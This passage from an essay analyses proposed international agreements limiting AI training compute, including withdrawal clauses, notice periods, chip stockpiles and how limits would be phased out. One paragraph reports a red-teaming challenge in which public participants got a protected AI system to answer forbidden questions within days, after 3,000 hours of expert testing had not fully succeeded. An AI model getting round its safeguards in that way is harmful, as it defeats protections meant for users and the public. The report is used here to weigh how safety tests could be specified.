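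The critic adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear warning signal because radar can detect a missile launch, while warning of a dangerous AI project would depend on the opinion of experts who often disagree. The plan also has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. He also thinks the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land, when both would bargain for their own interests.

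A co-author of *Plan A* replied to the critic that even a loosely structured deal would be better than an unrestrained race, and asked for suggestions for better procedures. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says the heavy losses from destruction are deliberate, because a country won't attack over a tariff if it would lose its own data centres in return. If Canada or Mongolia declined to host, he would look for another country, and he thinks several would welcome the money and influence.

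The reply makes a fair case that the world would be safer with such a deal, but it doesn't show that a government would sign one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a partial precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles by limiting their defences. But those missiles already threatened both countries, whereas *Plan A* would create a new vulnerability. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. *Plan A* itself puts the chance that something like the plan happens at 5 to 20 percent.

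### Leaving the agreement lawfully

A party can regain prohibited compute without cheating by withdrawing under the terms of the agreement, keeping its chips and starting training when its obligations end. This may be more attractive than cheating, because a lawful withdrawal does less damage to the party's reputation.

Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None states criteria that, if met, would void the whole treaty. They mostly specify what happens when a state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Several let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The required notice ranges from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington treaty.

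Even if an agreement has no withdrawal clause, the general law of treaties lets a state leave if the parties intended to allow it or, in rare cases, after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

Finke argues for a four-month notice period because of the same danger. He imagines an outsider that has acquired enough chips for a run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once could resume in time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 agreements. Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if there were no such outsider.

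The calculation assumes a limit about as large as one American data centre's contribution to a frontier training run. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, an outsider with 1,000 stored chips could finish a training run of that size in seven weeks, and a member that had to wait four months would respond far too late. Smaller sites are quicker to build, so Finke's reasoning implies that a lower limit needs a shorter notice period.

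### A party that prepares before giving notice

Finke's four-month period protects a member against an outsider, but a longer period better protects the remaining members against one that leaves.

Suppose a party with 100,000 chips wants to leave the agreement. It spends a year building and equipping a data centre, which it truthfully describes as an inference site. It also collects training data and writes the code, then gives notice. On day 120 it starts training, and on day 149 it completes a run of 10^26 FLOP. The table shows when a rival with the same number of chips could start.

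| Rival's chips and reaction | Day the rival starts training |
|---|---|
| Running under supervision; gives its own notice the same day | 120 |
| Running under supervision; gives its own notice a month later | 150 |
| In storage; builds as fast as xAI did, from the first day | About 122 |
| In storage; builds at the typical American speed | About 730 |

The rival keeps pace only if it reacts at once and either has its chips already running or builds at record speed. If it hesitates for a month, it starts the day after the other party has finished. Four months of notice is therefore enough for parties that kept their chips in use, but not for a party that stored or destroyed them. A government that expected this would refuse to store or destroy its chips, which brings back the original dilemma.

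Some of this depends on how the agreement is written. Under the Washington treaty, notice from one country ended the agreement for everyone two years later, so the others didn't have to spend a month deciding whether to follow. An AI agreement could copy that rule and also keep surplus chips sealed until the last day of the notice period, which would probably delay the departing party by the few more weeks needed to install them. Inspectors would have to stay until that day, because a party that has announced its departure has less to lose by cheating in the final weeks.

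A notice period also gives diplomats time to work. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then reversed the decision before the period ended. But it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and many countries still don't accept that the withdrawal was lawful.

### What happens when the limits end

An agreement with a fixed end date in effect gives everyone notice of its end on the day they sign. Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the final period preparing for it, and that the parties might have to extend the restrictions to cover these preparations.

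A party that holds more chips when the agreement ends can make a bigger jump in training compute. Suppose a party starts with 500,000 H100-equivalents and doubles its stock every year of a five-year agreement. It ends with 16 million. A run of 10^27 FLOP that once took 58 days now takes less than two, and in 58 days the party could complete a run 32 times as large. An early collapse of the agreement would have a similar effect. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years.

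A cap on the total stock would prevent this jump, and Kokotajlo calls Forethought's alternative of banning new data centres very reasonable. He wants the extra chips because a safer way of building AI might need ten times as much computing, and therefore ten times the hardware.

Finke would end the limits by raising them gradually. If the parties in the example tripled the training limit every six months from 10^24 FLOP, they would need ten steps, or five years, to reach the largest run that 16 million chips could complete in 58 days. But a party that already owned the 16 million chips could skip the remaining steps at any time. The increases would be more secure if the parties released hardware at the same pace, by unsealing or licensing more of the stored chips at each step. The parties could then stop after any step that went badly.

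Somebody would also have to decide when each step is safe. Fixed dates are easy to verify but don't measure risk, while safety tests are more informative but hard to specify. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers to ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened a version of the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

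Finke would therefore leave the conditions to a new organisation, which would have five years to propose them. If the parties couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Unless the text made extension automatic, a party that wanted to leave could refuse to extend it and keep every chip it had accumulated, without needing an extraordinary event or giving four months' notice.
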